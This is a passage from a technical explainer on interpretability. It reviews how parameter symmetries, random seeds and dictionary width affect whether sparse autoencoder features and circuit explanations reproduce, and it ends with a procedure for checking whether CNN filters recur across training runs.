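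Reordering or rescaling the units therefore doesn't change the effect of removing one, but rotating them does. Removing one of the filters in Q lowers the output to 20 or 4, and neither number is informative about rises. With a ReLU between the layers, a rotation usually changes the function, so the effect of removing a unit depends less on an arbitrary choice of rotation.

Even with a ReLU, removing one unit can understate a feature's contribution if the layer contains duplicates. If a layer holds the rise filter twice, with outgoing weights 0.5 and 1.5, removing the first copy takes away only a quarter of their combined contribution. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, identify a quantity that avoids this problem in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They group units whose filters and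 biases are multiples of one another, multiply the norm of each unit's incoming weights by its outgoing weight, and add up the products within each group. The total is 2.83 both for the two copies and for a single rise filter with outgoing weight 2, and none of the symmetries they catalogue changes it.

The similarity between a layer's responses to two inputs is less dependable. Suppose a layer has only a rise channel, which outputs 3 on the window 2, 2, 5 and 0 on the window 5, 2, 2. The inner product of the two responses is 0. Adding a level channel that outputs 7 on both windows raises the inner product to 49, but if the new channel's outgoing weight is zero, the network still computes the same function. Theiss and colleagues constructed networks that compute exactly the same function but have almost uncorrelated similarity patterns, and others that compute different functions but have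 highly correlated ones. They also proved that, under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest norm removes this ambiguity.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

The closest modern parallel to CTL is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features from the outputs of one layer of a trained model. It turns each vector of outputs into codes that are non-negative and mostly zero, then rebuilds the vector as a sum of the dictionary's directions weighted by those codes. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the vector has numbers. Since the model under study stays fixed, any difference between two dictionaries must come from the autoencoders.

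Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which helps rebuild the output. Paulo and Belrose matched the encoder vectors one-to-one, and separately the decoder vectors, using cosine similarity instead of correlation. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, which is an angle of about 45 degrees or less.

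By this rule, 42% of the features were shared. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Differences in the features' order or scale can't explain the mismatch, because the matching ignores order and training fixes the length of every decoder vector at 1.

Across nine runs with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description of it scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it would be active. The feature it was matched with in another run had a similarity to it of only 0.10. Features found in more runs tended to have better descriptions, though. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful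 decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

### Why wider dictionaries match less

The share of matching features falls sharply as the dictionary grows, as two figures from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* showed earlier. The full results, for autoencoders trained on a text-embedding model with two different seeds, are:

| Features | Nonzero codes per text | Features matched | Share |
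|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The researchers linked two features if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, then found the largest possible set of one-to-one links. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule that also checks the encoder. The researchers also allowed the widest dictionary twice as many nonzero codes, so width may not account for the whole drop. Paulo and Belrose varied width and the number of nonzero codes separately and found that increasing either one reduced the overlap.

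The share of matched features fell, but their number grew 38-fold. The paper's explanation is that the embeddings are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, and that dictionaries learn the most common of these first, so a wider dictionary adds many rarer, less reproducible ones. In support of this, 72.6% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary.

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports the same dependence on frequency in Pythia 160M. The average similarity between matched features was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. Its simulations suggest another reason why width matters. Dictionaries with 160 directions were trained on data generated from 80 known features. The best 80 learned directions matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. When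 a dictionary is this much wider than needed, several directions can represent the same true feature, and different runs learn different ones. Runs can therefore match poorly even if every run has found the true features.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose. On Pythia 160M, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs with TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest codes and set the rest to zero. This is compatible with the figure of 42%, which is the share of features above a similarity threshold. Song and colleagues also used half as many features and selected the training settings that gave the most consistent dictionaries.

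Song and colleagues use a theorem showing that the dictionary is unique up to order and scale if the data are exactly sparse and the examples cover enough combinations of features. For 16 features with three active at a time, the theorem uses 940,800 examples. A simulation of that size with only 50,000 examples still matched the true features with a score of 0.97, so the theorem requires more examples than necessary. But it also requires perfect reconstruction, which autoencoders do not achieve on real models.

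The studies disagree about which kind of autoencoder is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found that a penalty on the sum of the codes, like the one in CTL, gave more reproducible features than TopK. Song and colleagues found the reverse, partly because their penalised dictionaries contained many features that were rarely active. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, agree with Paulo and Belrose. At about the same sparsity, they found that 0.3% of features were unstable with a penalty on the sum, compared with 9.8% with TopK. But the penalised dictionary explained less of the variance in the model's outputs, 83% compared with 89% for TopK.

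### When only the subspace comes back

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one run reappeared in the other 95. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

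Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared, together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. In a simulation that shows how this can happen, the researchers built vectors of 32 numbers from 100 known features, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in one plane. Autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run. The directions they learned in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because different mixtures within it served equally well. As with the ambiguity between P and Q, an analyst can report the plane but shouldn't name the directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues note that they have not shown that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

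More training reduces the share of unstable features only up to a point, and that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (pieces of text). Good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are stable either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the full run, but on the language model Gemma-2-2B only 2% of the features met the paper's strict matching rule. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

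Features also differ between runs in vision models. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on the image model DINOv2 with four seeds and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 between matched concepts. They took this to mean that roughly half the concepts recur and the rest are new, but the average would also be 0.5 if every concept were 60 degrees from its match. In their example, the second most important concept for recognising a rabbit in one run had no close counterpart in another run, where the best match had a similarity of 0.58.

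Fel and colleagues address this instability by requiring every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This made the dictionaries considerably more stable, and a slightly relaxed version rebuilt the model's outputs as well as ordinary autoencoders did. Some of the agreement between runs then comes from the constraint, as it did when CTL's filter matrix had to be positive definite, although this constraint is at least tied to the data.

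### One network, thousands of explanations

Even a network with fixed weights can have several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The researchers asked which of these the network uses and which units carry it out. The network was small enough for them to check every possibility.

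The researchers first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. For each circuit, they listed every way to assign logic gates to its units that was consistent with the units' outputs. There were 535.8 assignments per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for units that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they set those units to their values from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed with perfect scores, across a total of 159 ways of assigning their steps to units.

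These counts include an algorithm twice if it appears in two places in the network, so they overstate the number of different algorithms. But the second search showed that the algorithm was not unique either. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

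One reply is that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts what the network does and how it responds to interventions. Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defends it. That paper treats an explanation as a simplified model used to answer a chosen set of questions about the network. It also distinguishes variation between seeds, which ordinary statistics can handle, from cases where incompatible explanations fit equally well. For networks with redundant pathways, it recommends more targeted interventions.

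This reply works for the questions someone has tested. If two explanations predict different results for a new intervention, an experiment can decide between them. If they predict the same results for every possible intervention, the choice doesn't matter for predicting or controlling the network, though it still matters for knowing which algorithm the network runs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) discusses the related objection that if a search merely samples from circuits that behave identically, a change in its conclusions shows only which circuit it happened to pick. In response to the pragmatic view, Song and colleagues accept that a dictionary may be only a useful decomposition, but argue that it is much more useful to science if its parts are stable.

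### A check for reproducible filters

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of interpretability research, recommends reporting how stable features are across seeds alongside how well they rebuild the model's outputs. The same can be done for the filters of a CNN or a CTL model:

1. Train at least five models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed.
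2. Scale every first-layer filter to length 1 and match the filters between each pair of runs by cosine similarity. If a ReLU follows, keep the sign, because a rise filter and a fall filter are different features. In later layers, match the channels' outputs on the same images instead.
3. For each filter, count how many other runs contain a match above a threshold chosen in advance.
4. Repeat the matching on filters that cannot have learned anything, and report both results.

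The last step matters most when filters are small. Suppose each run has 64 filters with random values, and a filter counts as matched if any filter in the other run is similar enough. The expected shares are:

| Values per filter | Similarity of at least 0.7 | Similarity of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (3 × 3, one channel) | 54% | 1.2% |
| 27 (3 × 3, colour) | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

A 3 × 3 filter has only nine values, so with a threshold of 0.7, five or six of the 64 random filters would have a match in all four other runs. A threshold that is strict for the long vectors of a language model can therefore be far too lenient for filters this small.

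Random values are also an easy baseline to beat, since trained filters tend to be smoother than noise. Untrained networks of the same design are an obvious addition. A harder test is to rotate the trained filters at random within their span, which shows whether individual filters recur or only the subspace does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests both kinds of comparison, as well as partly trained networks. Such baselines are needed because a readable feature doesn't prove that the model has learned anything. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well.

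Suppose five runs each learn 16 colour filters of 3 × 3 pixels. Ten filters from the first run have close matches in all the others, far more than in any baseline. Four have no individual matches, but 95% of their squared length lies in the span of four unmatched filters in each other run, compared with about 15% by chance. The remaining two have no match of either kind. The analyst can report that networks of this design, trained on these data, usually learn the ten filters and the four-dimensional subspace. Any interpretation of the last two filters should be explicitly limited to the first network.

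A feature can recur across seeds without the data being responsible. In an earlier example, a norm penalty made two filters identical in every run, although other filters would have fitted equally well. Principal components show this more clearly. Recomputing them on the same data normally gives the same directions up to sign, but when *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compared components from different collections of text, the median share that matched was 1%, against 26% to 59% for autoencoders. Anyone drawing conclusions about a whole domain should therefore vary the data as well as the seed. For CTL, repeating the check without the log-determinant penalty would also help show whether the penalty makes the filters more reproducible.

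A filter that appears in only one run can still matter. If a hospital's network has a filter that responds to a scanner's printed label, and removing that filter changes the diagnoses, the hospital needs to know about it even if no other run would have produced it.
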